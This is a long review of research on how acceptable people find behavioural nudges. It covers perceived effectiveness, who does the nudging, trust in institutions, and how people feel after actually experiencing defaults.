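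Respondents' own beliefs about effectiveness, by contrast, predicted acceptability better than anything else the researchers measured, including political orientation and trust in government. The researchers estimated this relationship with a logistic regression, which models the odds that someone finds an intervention acceptable. Perceived effectiveness one standard deviation higher was associated with log odds 1.64 to 2.18 higher, which multiplies the odds by 5.2 to 8.8. If half of the people with average expectations of a nudge's effectiveness find it acceptable, the model predicts that 84 to 90 percent of otherwise similar people with expectations one standard deviation higher will too.

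In most such studies, participants judge how well an intervention would work in general, which combines its effect on themselves with its effect on others. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* separates the two. Members of the Dutch consumer panel rated from 1 to 5 how much each of seven interventions would influence their own decisions, and how much it would influence other people's. They expected all seven to influence others more than themselves.

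Only expected influence on oneself was consistently related to acceptability. For every intervention, each extra point of expected influence on oneself went with higher acceptability. The increase ranged from 0.21 points for requiring people to make an active choice to 0.37 points for telling them what others do. Expected influence on others had no reliable relationship with acceptability for four interventions and a weak positive one for information. The relationship was negative for the two least acceptable interventions, telling people what others do and changing how options are presented.

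One interpretation is that people welcome a nudge they expect to respond to themselves, but see it as manipulative when they imagine it working on everyone else. The acceptability index partly builds in this result, since one of its four questions is whether the intervention is manipulative. However, the results were very similar when *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* used a single question about whether the intervention was a good idea. The paper notes that earlier studies had found positive relationships for both kinds of influence, so the negative ones need replication. The panel was also unusual, since its members were 83 percent male, 62 years old on average, and wealthier than the Dutch population.

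Half of the panel read that policymakers would use the interventions, and half read that financial companies would. This made no practical difference. The researchers' preferred explanation is that trust in both was very low in the Netherlands at the time. The only reliable gap was for defaults, which scored 3.32 when companies used them and 3.14 when policymakers did.

Respondents who expect a reminder to affect their decisions may also expect it to improve them, but the Dutch survey didn't measure this. Gold and colleagues did ask about change for the better, and found that people's desire to change partly explained the link between their answers and how acceptable they found the nudge.

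### Whether belief causes approval

All these correlations could arise because approval shapes beliefs about effectiveness, rather than the other way round. People may decide that moving the sweets will work because they like the idea, or call it pointless because they resent it. Petrescu and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people try to keep their opinions consistent. That could explain why people underestimate the effectiveness of taxes, a measure they dislike. The researchers called for experiments to test which causes which.

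The Dutch paper lists eleven studies that link perceived effectiveness to acceptability and describes all of their evidence as correlational. But one of the eleven, the English survey by Reynolds and colleagues, randomly assigned respondents to three equal groups. Support was 60 percent among those who read only a description of the policy, 63 percent among those who also read that, according to research, it would reduce the behaviour in question, and 65 percent among those who read that it would do so by 10 percent. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

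Other experiments have produced effects of about this size. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, combined 35 results from 30,858 people who either did or did not receive evidence that a policy works. The evidence raised support by 0.11 standard deviations. To turn this into percentages, the researchers assumed that opinions follow a bell curve and that people above some threshold support the policy:

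new support = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old support) + 0.11)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If support starts at 50 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ(0.11) is 0.54, so support rises to 54 percent. The same formula would raise Cadario and Chandon's figure of 43 percent support for smaller portions to 47 percent, still a minority.

Evidence that a policy does not work lowered support by 0.14 standard deviations, from 50 to 44 percent. This estimate rests on ten results, and when Reynolds and colleagues kept just the three with a lower risk of bias, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the same check, evidence that a policy works still raised support, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the experiments concerned health policies in the United States, and many of the policies were not nudges.

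*Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health* reports another online experiment in which evidence also had a small but clear effect on support.

In the English survey, perceived effectiveness correlated strongly with acceptability, but reading evidence of effectiveness hardly changed support. Each extra point of perceived effectiveness went with between 0.61 and 0.83 points more acceptability, both on seven-point scales. Reynolds and colleagues offer two explanations. First, most respondents still said the policy would not be effective after reading that it would be, so the evidence can't have influenced them much. Second, part of the correlation may come from people deciding whether they support a policy and then judging its effectiveness to match.

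The published averages allow a check on how much the first explanation can account for. Across the 12 policies, respondents who read either message rated effectiveness at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.49 among those who read none. Their acceptability ratings averaged 4.83, compared with 4.65. Approval therefore rose by 0.18 points and belief in effectiveness by 0.24, a ratio of about three quarters, which is within the range the correlations imply. These figures suggest that the messages had little effect on approval mainly because they had little effect on belief.

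This calculation is rough because each of the two changes has a margin of error of nearly 0.1 points. It also assumes that the messages affected approval only by changing beliefs about effectiveness. A sentence that begins by citing research might also suggest that experts favour the policy, and respondents could approve for that reason. The result makes reverse causation less necessary as an explanation but does not rule it out.

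Some experiments avoid the problem of disbelief by telling people to take effectiveness as given. Sunstein, for example, asked respondents to assume that the automatic nudge worked better. *Public acceptability of population-level interventions to reduce alcohol consumption* (Pechey, Burge and colleagues, 2014) used a similar method with 1,202 British adults. It reports a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary. Each package combined policies, such as a minimum price for alcohol or fewer shops selling it, with predicted numbers of alcohol-related crimes, hospital admissions and heavy drinkers. According to Petrescu and colleagues' summary, both the type of policy and its expected effects influenced people's choices. Because the researchers set the expected effects, liking a policy cannot explain the influence of those effects.

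These designs show that effectiveness can change what people choose, at least when they accept the figures. They may overstate how much it matters in practice, because people are more likely to consider effectiveness when they are given a number for it. In ordinary surveys, and probably in public debate, people rely on their own guesses. Gold and colleagues found these guesses hard to change when they presented arguments for and against each method.

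People can approve of a policy without strongly believing that it works. In the English survey, 68 percent of those who read no evidence supported smaller cigarette packs, although they rated the policy's effectiveness at only 3.2 out of 7. Belief also doesn't guarantee approval. Among people who expected a tobacco policy to be equally effective, smokers rated its acceptability 1.08 points lower than non-smokers did. The survey estimated that acceptability was 0.66 points higher for each additional point of belief, so a smoker would need to rate the policy's effectiveness 1.6 points higher than a non-smoker to find it equally acceptable. That is about seven times the change in belief that the messages produced.

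As Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge, there is still no direct evidence of the reverse effect, in which approval changes beliefs about effectiveness. Researchers could look for it by making a nudge more attractive without changing how well it works. For example, they might tell only one of two groups of customers that moving the sweets also made room for more seats, then ask both groups how much the move would reduce sugar consumption. If the group that heard about the seats expected a larger reduction, liking the nudge would have made it seem more effective.

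## Who is doing the nudging

Reisch and Sunstein named no political party or leader in their questionnaire, so respondents judged each policy without knowing who wanted it. Outside a survey, people usually know who is behind a nudge. A customer who notices that the sweets have moved knows that the manager moved them, and she may wonder whether the manager cares about her health or earns more on salads.

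### Politicians and their causes

Most complaints about nudging came from the left when David Cameron's government took it up in Britain, and from the right when Barack Obama's administration did so in the United States. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) suspected that critics on both sides were reacting to the government or its aims rather than to nudging. They tested this in four experiments, reported in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*.

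In the first study, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five techniques, such as automatic enrolment and telling people what others do. The researchers paired each technique at random with an example of its use. Two examples had liberal aims (getting more poor people to claim food stamps, and more pupils into safe-sex classes). Two had conservative aims (getting more high earners to claim a tax break on capital gains, and more pupils into classes on intelligent design, the view that life shows the work of a designer). A fifth version had no political content.

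The instructions told respondents to set the example aside and judge the technique "as a general approach to public policy". Respondents rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the negative ratings, then averaged all six.

Respondents failed to set the example aside. The table's two middle columns show, in standard deviations of the ratings, how much more people at each end of the political scale liked a nudge when its example or sponsor matched their politics.

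| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Political example | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 adults | Bush or Obama administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 city mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

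These are predictions from a straight line fitted to everyone's answers, so people nearer the centre showed less bias. In the first experiment, exact moderates had a predicted bias of 0.18 standard deviations in favour of the liberal examples.

Only the second experiment changed who was doing the nudging. All participants read about the same law, which encourages companies to enrol employees in a retirement plan they can opt out of. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others read that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. The result of this experiment is less secure than that of the first. Tannenbaum and colleagues left out 73 people who already knew of the law, and including them raises the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12. The p-values for officials and mayors are one-sided, meaning they count gaps only in the predicted direction, so the mayors' result is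 weak too. The evidence that people judge a nudge by its political aim is therefore stronger than the evidence that they judge it by the politician.

The party gap disappeared when the researchers removed the political content. Among people who read no political example, the correlation between conservatism and approval was 0.00. Among those who read only that "lawmakers" had enforced the pension law, it was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

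Some people object to nudges on principle. When no political example was given, respondents with more libertarian views tended to rate the techniques lower (a correlation of −0.22). With an example, that correlation shrank to −0.10, and respondents who liked the example's aim tended to rate the technique higher (a correlation of 0.30). This suggests that a libertarian who favours lower taxes may accept a nudge that helps people claim a tax break.

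### The motives people suspect

People infer something about a nudge's purpose from the name of the politician behind it, and they may do the same with a company or a friend. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018), in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, asked 226 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "I am glad that [source] made this change". Respondents rated each nudge more than once, with a different source each time.

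| Nudge | From a company | From the government | From a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller plates | 4.24 | 4.25 | 4.78 |
| Changing whether a beef label states lean or fat content | 4.09 | 3.50 | not asked |
| Organ donation default | 3.80 | 4.18 | not asked |
| Calling a carbon charge on flights an "offset" | 4.42 | 4.30 | not asked |

Respondents preferred the smaller plates to come from a friend, but they had no general preference between companies and governments. They were happier for a grocery store to change the beef label and for the government to change the organ donation default. The small difference on the carbon charge could be due to chance.

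Respondents also said why they thought each source had made the change, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. For the smaller plates, 77 percent of the answers about the restaurant named costs or profit, while the most common answer about both the government and the friend was healthier eating. Acceptability averaged 5.09 when people thought the motive was environmental, 4.66 when they thought it was health and 3.72 when they thought it was financial. Acceptability differed more between the financial motive and either of the other two than between any two sources in the table above.

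Bang and colleagues conclude that the source itself matters less than the intentions people attribute to it. Their regression supports this for companies, which scored 0.49 points below a friend before the researchers accounted for motives and only 0.10 points below afterwards. For governments, the gap shrank only from 0.57 to 0.38 points. The remaining gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so suspicion about motives doesn't fully explain why people preferred a friend to the government.

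The beef label doesn't fit the explanation either. People gave financial motives in 80 percent of their answers about the store and 23 percent of those about the government, yet they preferred the store to make the change. Perhaps they expect a store to decide how it describes its own meat and find it odd for the government to do so.

The researchers also did not assign motives, so cause and effect may be reversed. A person who already dislikes small plates may decide that the restaurant is being stingy. An experiment would be more convincing if it told some respondents that a restaurant wanted to save money and others that it wanted to improve their health.

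Part of the friend's advantage came from how effective respondents expected the nudge to be. They expected a nudge from a company or the government to influence them about 0.6 points less than the same nudge from a friend, but the source made much less difference to how much they expected it to influence others. Holding these expectations constant reduced the friend's advantage by more than a third. People may be reluctant to admit that a company or a government could sway them, or they may pay more attention to friends.

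### Resenting a nudge towards one's own choice

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, found that many people objected to a government nudge even though they already wanted the outcome, so they were not judging it only by its aim. The researchers asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine an employer that offers a savings account with attractive interest. Employees can pay in up to 8 percent of their salary, but they cannot withdraw the money for ten years.

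One group could either choose an amount every month or join an arrangement that deducted 8 percent automatically until they cancelled it. The government had no part in this offer. The other groups learned that the government required employers to enrol everyone in the same arrangement, and said whether they would opt out. All the students also said how they felt about the government enrolling people.

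| Percent of students | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if left to choose | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| Would stay in if the government had them enrolled | 42–55 | 68–70 | 60–65 |
| Would join if left to choose, but dislike the government policy (as a share of those who would join) | 59 | 26 | 42 |

The ranges in the second row come from two groups that answered the questions in different orders. In every country, fewer students would stay in the arrangement than would have joined it freely. Arad and Rubinstein suggest this may be reactance to the government's pressure.

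However, the experiment introduced government involvement and automatic enrolment at the same time. Students might have been just as resentful of an employer who enrolled them without asking. The students who had first been offered a free choice were also more negative about the policy than the others, probably because they could see the alternative of simply asking people. This fits Davidai and Shafir's finding that automatic policies look worse beside another option.

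The choices were also hypothetical. Real defaults work largely because many people never get round to opting out, but here every student had to decide. The results are good evidence that students resented the policy, but weaker evidence that they would give up the savings to protest against it.

In a separate experiment on healthy eating, 19 percent of German students, 14 percent of Israelis and 25 percent of Americans said that the government should not intervene at all. Most of them said this was because eating habits are a private matter. Redesigning a nudge would not satisfy them if the government were still behind it.

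### Employers compared with governments

In a third experiment, with 587 students, Arad and Rubinstein varied only who was doing the nudging. The students read that a certain type of background music unconsciously leads people to avoid unhealthy food. One group was told that the government had decided to require workplace cafeterias to play it, and the other that employers had decided to play it themselves.

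The students also compared the music with green labels on healthy food, given various levels of effectiveness. Some chose the labels even when the music would work better, so they would give up some benefit to avoid the music.

| Percent of students | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about music from the government | 35 | 45 | 31 |
| Negative about music from employers | 25 | 18 | 14 |
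| Prefer less effective labels, government | 61 | 67 | 55 |
| Prefer less effective labels, employers | 58 | 59 | 36 |

People opposed the music less when it came from employers. The difference was clear in Israel and the United States but could be due to chance in Germany. Americans were the only group whose willingness to give up effectiveness changed much.

For the green labels, the source made no significant difference in any country. But at most 6 percent of students opposed the labels even when the government required them, which left little room for opposition to be lower when the labels came from employers. People who see nothing wrong with a nudge may have no reason to ask who is behind it.

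German and Israeli students agreed more strongly that diet is not the employer's business than that it is not the government's. Their answers therefore don't support the idea that students accepted the music from employers because they considered a workplace cafeteria the employer's business.

Fear of further interventions is a more likely explanation, at least outside Germany. When the government was responsible for an intervention, Israelis and Americans agreed more strongly that its success would lead to others in areas where people disagree about the right choice. Leaving an employer is also easier than leaving a country, though the experiment did not test whether this mattered.

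Concern about manipulation was common in both cases. It was one of the main predictors of opposition to the employers' music in all three countries, and about half of the students who did not oppose the government's music still thought it inappropriate to influence citizens without their knowledge. Changing the source can reduce opposition to a hidden nudge without removing the objection to hiding it.

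### Trust in institutions

If people fear what a government will do next, those who trust their institutions should approve of more nudges. Sunstein and colleagues examined this in *Trusting Nudges?*, a five-country survey. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each of ten institutions: the armed forces, the police, the courts, the government, political parties, parliament, the civil service, universities, the European Union and the United Nations. Adding these ratings gives a trust score between 10 and 70. Respondents also reported how much they trusted governmental institutions in general.

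In a regression that held country and the other measured characteristics constant, each extra point of trust was associated with approving 0.33 percentage points more of the 15 policies. Someone who trusts every institution one step more would therefore approve of 3.3 percentage points more, or about half a policy. The 60-point gap between the lowest and highest possible trust scores corresponds to 20 percentage points, or three policies.

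Sunstein and colleagues call trust and approval highly correlated. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is moderate in size. A one-step increase in trust in all ten institutions makes about as much difference to approval as a one-step increase in concern about the environment.

The effect looks larger for some individual policies. For government encouragement of green energy defaults, the predicted approval of an otherwise average person rises from about 55 percent at the lowest trust score to almost 95 percent at the highest, though few people are likely to be at either end of the scale.

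Trust in institutions was also linked to approval of subliminal advertising, about as strongly as to approval of the other policies. So people who trust institutions seem more willing to accept even influence they cannot notice. Trust in other people in general had no clear link to approval.

Even with trust included, most of the variation in approval remains unexplained. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain. Trust may lead people to approve of nudges, but people who like what their government does may also trust it more, and some respondents may give favourable answers to every question.

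Denmark shows how little trust can explain about a whole country's approval of nudges. Danes have high trust in their government, but with trust held constant, their approval was 7 points below the American level. Among individuals, a gap that size would take a difference of about 21 points on the trust score. South Korea's 14-point lead over the United States is equivalent to about 42 points of trust.

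### What divides people within European countries

Low approval in a country can mean that most people are lukewarm or that some groups are strongly opposed. Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues (2017), in *Which Europeans like nudges?*, looked for such divisions in the 2015 European data. They chose the two countries with the lowest approval, Denmark and Hungary, and the two with the highest, Italy and the United Kingdom.

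For each policy, the researchers counted how many characteristics of respondents, such as age, household type or region, significantly predicted approval. They treated a high count as a sign of controversy because it means different groups disagree. By this measure, automatic nudges were more controversial in Denmark and Hungary, and deliberative ones in Italy and the United Kingdom, even though approval there was high.

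The most controversial policies tended to concern current political issues, such as eating meat. This agrees with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that people in the United States judged a technique by the cause it served. It also supports Reisch and Sunstein's guess that disputes over particular health policies made Danes wary, since people can generally trust their government and still be tired of its advice on food.

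But the number of significant predictors is a rough measure. The British sample had 1,805 people and the Italian one 741, and a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. The survey company also recorded different characteristics in each country. Comparing the two kinds of nudge within one country is therefore safer than comparing totals between countries.

By 2015 the British government had run a nudge unit for five years, and newspapers had often written about it. The other three countries had nothing as prominent, although some Danish authorities had begun to set up small teams. Britons' high approval suggests that people don't necessarily turn against nudges once they know their government uses them.

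### Consulting the public

Because trust and approval were linked, Sunstein and Reisch proposed that people might endorse nudges more if governments invited them to help with the planning. *Trusting Nudges?* did not test this, but Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien (2022) did in *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation*, with 171 people they recruited through social media in France.

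Each participant read about four nudges:

- A university lowers the default amount of sugar in its coffee machines.
- A hotel tells guests how many earlier guests reused their towels.
- A government sends text messages to encourage voting.
- A company shows employees a record of their working hours to reduce time spent surfing the internet.

For some participants, the descriptions added that the organisation had consulted representatives of the people affected when making the decision. Everyone then rated the nudges on a French version of the six-question scale that Tannenbaum and colleagues used.

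Mentioning the consultation significantly lowered acceptability for the coffee machines (p = 0.007) and the text messages (p = 0.018), and had no significant effect for the hotel and the company. Rafaï and colleagues give the two reductions as about 0.2 standard deviations. The reductions were probably larger, because a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two halves of such a small sample would have had a p-value near 0.2. The reported p-values imply gaps of around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

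The sample is too small to settle the matter. A cautious significance threshold for four scenarios is p < 0.0125 (0.05 / 4), and only the coffee result meets it. The reductions also seem to depend on wording. They appeared mainly when the description was about reducing unwanted behaviour, such as sugar consumption, and largely disappeared when it was about increasing desirable behaviour.

The researchers had expected the opposite and can only guess at the reasons. People may find it pointless to consult anyone about the sugar in a coffee machine. Those who dislike the nudge may also be annoyed to learn that other people's representatives agreed to it. Both reductions occurred with nudges by public organisations. In the two private cases, people may assume the motive is profit whatever the description says.

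The French experiment gives officials little reason to expect that telling people others were consulted will win them over. It leaves open the possibility that taking part in the consultation would. Someone who has argued about the cafeteria layout at a staff meeting may accept the result because she had a say, or because the discussion changed her mind.

### Why some studies find no effect

*The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* lists six earlier studies in which the source of an intervention affected how acceptable people found it. They include the experiments by Tannenbaum, Arad and Bang and their colleagues, and a 2018 study in which Evers and colleagues asked people in eight countries about nudges by industry, experts and policy makers. Sunstein and colleagues also mention an experiment by Osman and colleagues in which people trusted scientists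 who proposed nudges more than a government working group.

But the Dutch paper's own experiment found no practical difference between nudges from policymakers and from financial companies. Gold and colleagues also found little difference between nudges from researchers, advertisers and the government, although one might expect people to distrust advertisers most.

Averaging may hide some effects. In Bang and colleagues' survey, the company scored 0.59 points above the government on the beef label and 0.38 points below it on organ donation, but the average difference across all four nudges is only 0.08 points. Respondents in that survey also rated the same nudge from different sources, which drew their attention to the contrast, whereas Gold and colleagues gave each person a single source. This design difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Arad and Rubinstein also used separate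 groups and found large differences for the music.

What people know about the purpose probably matters more. Gold and colleagues assured every respondent that the methods were for people's own benefit, so respondents had little reason to suspect a different aim based on the designer's name. But Bush and Obama stand for opposing political programmes, and a restaurant that buys smaller plates could obviously profit from them. The source seems to matter most when people use it to work out what a nudge is for, or what the same organisation might do next.

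## What people report after they have been nudged

Nearly all the answers described so far come from people who read about a nudge but did not encounter it. Someone who reads that a cafeteria has moved its sweets has to guess how that would feel, and the description draws her attention to an influence she might not notice at lunch. A customer who has already chosen her food there can report whether the choice felt like her own.

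### Why the experience may differ from the description

Some researchers think the customer's report is the better evidence. If a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, the people it has affected seem best placed to judge. People are also bad at predicting their own feelings. De Ridder and colleagues note that people tend to be more critical of a nudge when they imagine its influence than after they have experienced it.

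Reactions to descriptions of nudges still matter, because voters and officials often argue about policies they have never lived under. Experience may not correct their expectations. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020) point out in *And How Would That Make You Feel?* that someone who doesn't notice a nudge cannot learn from it that nudges leave her feeling free.

In their first study, 455 people imagined moving into a flat and choosing from 14 green amenities that would each add to the rent. Those who saw a form with every amenity already ticked, followed by an explanation of the technique, expected to feel less autonomous than those who saw a blank form (3.36 versus 3.89 on a 1-to-5 scale). Openly asking people to tick as many as possible did not lower the rating.

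A later study with 750 people tested whether the explanation caused the worry. Expected autonomy was 3.65 without a nudge, 3.48 with an explained default, and 3.22 when the explanation added that people usually don't notice nudges. Only the 3.22 was reliably lower than the score without a nudge. Wachner and colleagues conclude that negative expectations come mainly from the thought of being influenced without noticing, but the difference between the two explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

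### Defaults that changed choices but not ratings

Respondents in Jung and Mellers' survey saw defaults as a threat to autonomy. A team of psychologists in Gothenburg ran three online experiments with 2,083 participants to test whether people feel this threat just after a default has influenced them. Each participant faced an opt-out default favouring the green or charitable option, an opt-in default favouring the other option, or an active choice with nothing preselected.

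In the first two experiments, participants furnished an imaginary flat by choosing between green and standard versions of ten appliances. The green versions added $1 to $7 each to the monthly rent. In the third experiment, participants received a real bonus of 20 cents and decided whether to keep it or donate it to hurricane relief. The bonus was small, but large relative to their basic pay of 50 cents.

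Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 9. Six measured autonomy, meaning how much control participants felt they had and how deliberately they had chosen. One measured satisfaction with the choice, and four asked whether the format had threatened their freedom by trying to influence them.

| Experiment | Format | Green appliances or donors | Autonomy | Satisfaction | Threat to freedom |
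|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (290 people) | Opt-out | 6.75 of 10 | 7.88 | 8.13 | 2.33 |
| | Active choice | 4.23 | 7.78 | 7.78 | 2.50 |
| | Opt-in | 3.38 | 7.55 | 7.72 | 2.16 |
| Flat (606 people) | Opt-out | 7.46 of 10 | 7.84 | 7.97 | 2.36 |
| | Active choice | 4.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 2.27 |
| | Opt-in | 4.14 | 7.49 | 7.57 | 2.35 |
| Donation (1,187 people) | Opt-out | 44% | 7.92 | 8.02 | 2.95 |
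| | Active choice | 36% | 7.92 | 7.93 | 2.55 |
| | Opt-in | 26% | 7.90 | 7.89 | 2.54 |

The opt-out default changed choices in every experiment, but people who faced it never reported reliably less autonomy or satisfaction. Across the experiments combined, people reported 0.04 standard deviations more autonomy with the opt-out default than with an active choice. The margin of error, from 0.07 lower to 0.14 higher, rules out a large average loss of autonomy.

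In the donation experiment, people noticed that the opt-out format was pushing them, as the higher threat rating shows, but they hardly minded. Their objections to it averaged 2.64 out of 9, compared with 2.59 for the opt-in default.

Before choosing, half of the participants in the second and third experiments read that the format of the choice could influence people, and in which direction. This made no reliable difference to any rating when the choice concerned the flat. When it concerned the donation, the autonomy rating fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.84, and perceived threat rose from 2.51 to 2.85. But these changes were not specific to the opt-out default, so learning about the nudge did not turn people against it.

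This evidence about disclosure is weaker than it looks, because many participants didn't take in the information. When the researchers asked about it later, 38 percent answered incorrectly in the second experiment and 47 percent in the third. Among those who answered correctly in the donation experiment, which involved real money, 43 percent donated with the opt-out default and 35 percent with the opt-in default, a difference that could be due to chance. The default may not have influenced them much, so their high autonomy ratings are poor evidence of how people feel when they know that a nudge has changed their decision.

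A small change in the average can also reflect a large loss of felt autonomy among a few people. The opt-out default raised donations by about 9 percentage points over an active choice, so it probably changed the decisions of about 9 people in 100. If each of them felt one point less autonomous and nobody else was affected, the average would fall by 0.09 points. The margin of error for this comparison is about 0.17 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size.

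People who donated reported more autonomy than people who kept the money, and the gap was roughly the same in all three formats. This is evidence against a large hidden group of reluctant donors in the opt-out group, because they should have made the gap smaller there.

### The same default, imagined and real

*The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) used the same default in a description that people judged and in a real choice, whereas the Gothenburg team did not ask anyone to judge a description of their defaults. Its online questionnaire asked people whether they would take a longer version, which took five more minutes for no extra pay.

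In one study, 451 people imagined being asked this question. Those who saw the longer version preselected, and then read why, expected to be less satisfied with their choice than those who saw a neutral form. They also expected slightly less autonomy (3.80 compared with 3.96 out of 5), though this difference could be due to chance. In another study, 454 people actually answered the question. Preselecting the longer version raised the share who took it from 45 to 61 percent, without any detectable effect on autonomy or satisfaction.

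In the third study, some of the 1,322 participants imagined the choice and others really made it. Among those who imagined it, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with an unexplained default and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the explained default scored reliably lower than no default. Among those who really chose, neither the default nor the explanation affected autonomy.

These results suggest that people overestimate how much a default will bother them. However, the default in the third study did not reliably affect what people chose. About 49 percent took the longer version with the default, compared with 43 percent without it. People have little reason to feel less autonomous if a nudge did not influence them.

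Finding a loss in one setting and none in the other also doesn't prove that the settings differ. Wachner and colleagues avoided comparing them directly because imagining a choice differs from making one in other ways. For example, being unable to answer the question might itself reduce a person's sense of autonomy. The expected loss was also small, at about 0.2 points, and the decision involved only five minutes of someone's time.

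### Cases in which people reported a loss

Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, did find a loss after people had chosen. They asked 139 psychology students at the University of Crete to choose a health insurance plan, telling them that the European Union was testing subsidised plans for postgraduates. Some students chose from three plans and others from nine. For half of each group, one plan was already ticked, and students read on the form that the European Union had selected it.

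When students chose among three plans, the default lowered their ratings of how much the choice was their own from 6.16 to 5.06 out of 7, but it made no difference when they chose among nine. Arvanitis and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people may welcome a default when there are too many options to compare.

Two other autonomy scores, for how much choice students felt they had and how comfortable they were with it, did not change. Neither did their sense of competence, their energy or their motivation. Because the study tested six outcomes, a cautious threshold for significance is 0.0083 (0.05 / 6). The drop with three plans easily meets this threshold (p < 0.001), but the evidence that the number of plans matters just misses it (p = 0.009). The size of the drop is also uncertain, because each of the four groups had only about 35 students.

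The affected score came from statements such as "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts". A lower rating may be accurate. The plan with the tick attracted 58 percent of students when it was the default and 39 percent when it was not, so about a third of those who kept the default would probably have chosen another plan without it. Students who kept the default also rated themselves lower on this score (4.83) than those who rejected it (5.88). The Gothenburg team averaged questions about control and deliberateness together, which may have hidden this kind of loss, because a person can feel free and satisfied while recognising that the choice was not entirely her own.

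The stakes are much higher under a Dutch organ donation law. In 2020, the Netherlands began writing to adults who had not recorded a decision about donating, and it registered those who ignored two letters as having no objection. Because the letters went out province by province, Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues (2022), in *Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?*, could survey people before and after they received them.

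| Group | Autonomy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Registered a choice before the law | 4.20 |
| Received a letter and registered a choice (111 people) | 3.95 |
| Still waiting for a letter | 3.62 |
| Ignored the letters and were registered by default (52 people) | 3.28 |

The default determined the outcome only for the 52 people who did nothing, and they reported the least autonomy. The combined average for the two groups that had received letters is 3.74, slightly higher than for the people still waiting, so that average alone would make the default look harmless.

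The default may not have caused their low autonomy ratings. People who ignore official letters may already feel less able to make such decisions, and someone who did nothing will naturally disagree with a statement like "I deliberated this decision". Wachner and colleagues told each person their registration status before asking about autonomy, which makes the ratings more informative in one respect, because people knew what the default had done.

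### Nudging people who had refused

Researchers at King's College London nudged people who had said they did not want to be nudged. They first explained what a nudge is to 1,518 British citizens, using defaults as examples, and asked for their consent to be nudged towards a choice that would improve welfare. 71 percent agreed and 29 percent refused.

Everyone then decided how much of any survey winnings, which could be up to £10, to give to a charity of their choice. The researchers marked £2 as the default whether or not a person had consented. Those who had consented gave £4.50 on average and those who had refused gave £4.10, a difference that could be due to chance.

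Next, the researchers revealed the nudge and told the refusers that it had gone against their wishes. Only 7 percent of refusers and 6 percent of the others wanted to change their donation, and the average donations stayed the same. But on scales from 0 to 10, refusers reported 1.3 points more resentment, 0.85 points less support for the nudge and 1.55 points less happiness. They also seemed to regret their donation slightly more, but this result did not hold in every analysis.

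The researchers conclude that a nudge still works on people who have refused it, but lowers their welfare. Their design cannot establish either claim. The study had no group without a default, so the two groups' similar donations could mean that the default influenced both or neither.

Even before the nudge, the refusers were less trusting and more right-leaning than the others, and they may have been less happy too. The differences in resentment, support and happiness remained when the researchers matched people with similar measured characteristics. But the researchers overrode every refusal, so they could not compare the refusers with people whose refusal they had respected.

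The experiment does show that people can still object to a nudge after experiencing it. People who had objected in advance were more resentful afterwards, though almost none of them wanted their money back. People can therefore be content with a choice without accepting the way someone influenced it.

### Living with graphic warnings

All these studies concern defaults, and most measure how people feel about their own choice rather than whether they support a policy. Hall, Marteau and colleagues (2018), in *Public Support for Pictorial Warnings on Cigarette Packs*, measured support for a policy after people had lived with a nudge that was hard to overlook. They randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California to have either pictorial or text-only warnings on their own cigarette packs for four weeks. The pictorial warnings raised smokers' support for a law requiring them.

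The random assignment matters because opinion was changing anyway. Gravely, Meng and colleagues (2023) report in *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* that support for pictorial warnings among American smokers and people who had quit rose from 38 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2020, although no such warnings were in force. A researcher who only compared support before and after a new law could mistake a trend like this for the effect of experience.

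Four weeks is a short time, and the volunteers may have been more eager to quit than most smokers, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health acknowledges in *Pictures on cigarette packs, warning of smoking dangers, increased quit attempts*. In the same trial, the pictures also increased smokers' intentions and attempts to quit, so some smokers may have come to support the warnings because the warnings had made them want to quit. In that case, the nudge itself produced part of the later approval, much as Gretchen came to like the salads her employer had made more visible.

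### Fading objections or an unnoticed loss

People object more to nudges described in a survey than to nudges they have experienced. One explanation is that surveys exaggerate objections that fade in practice. Another is that people lose some control over their choices without noticing, and would object if they thought about it.

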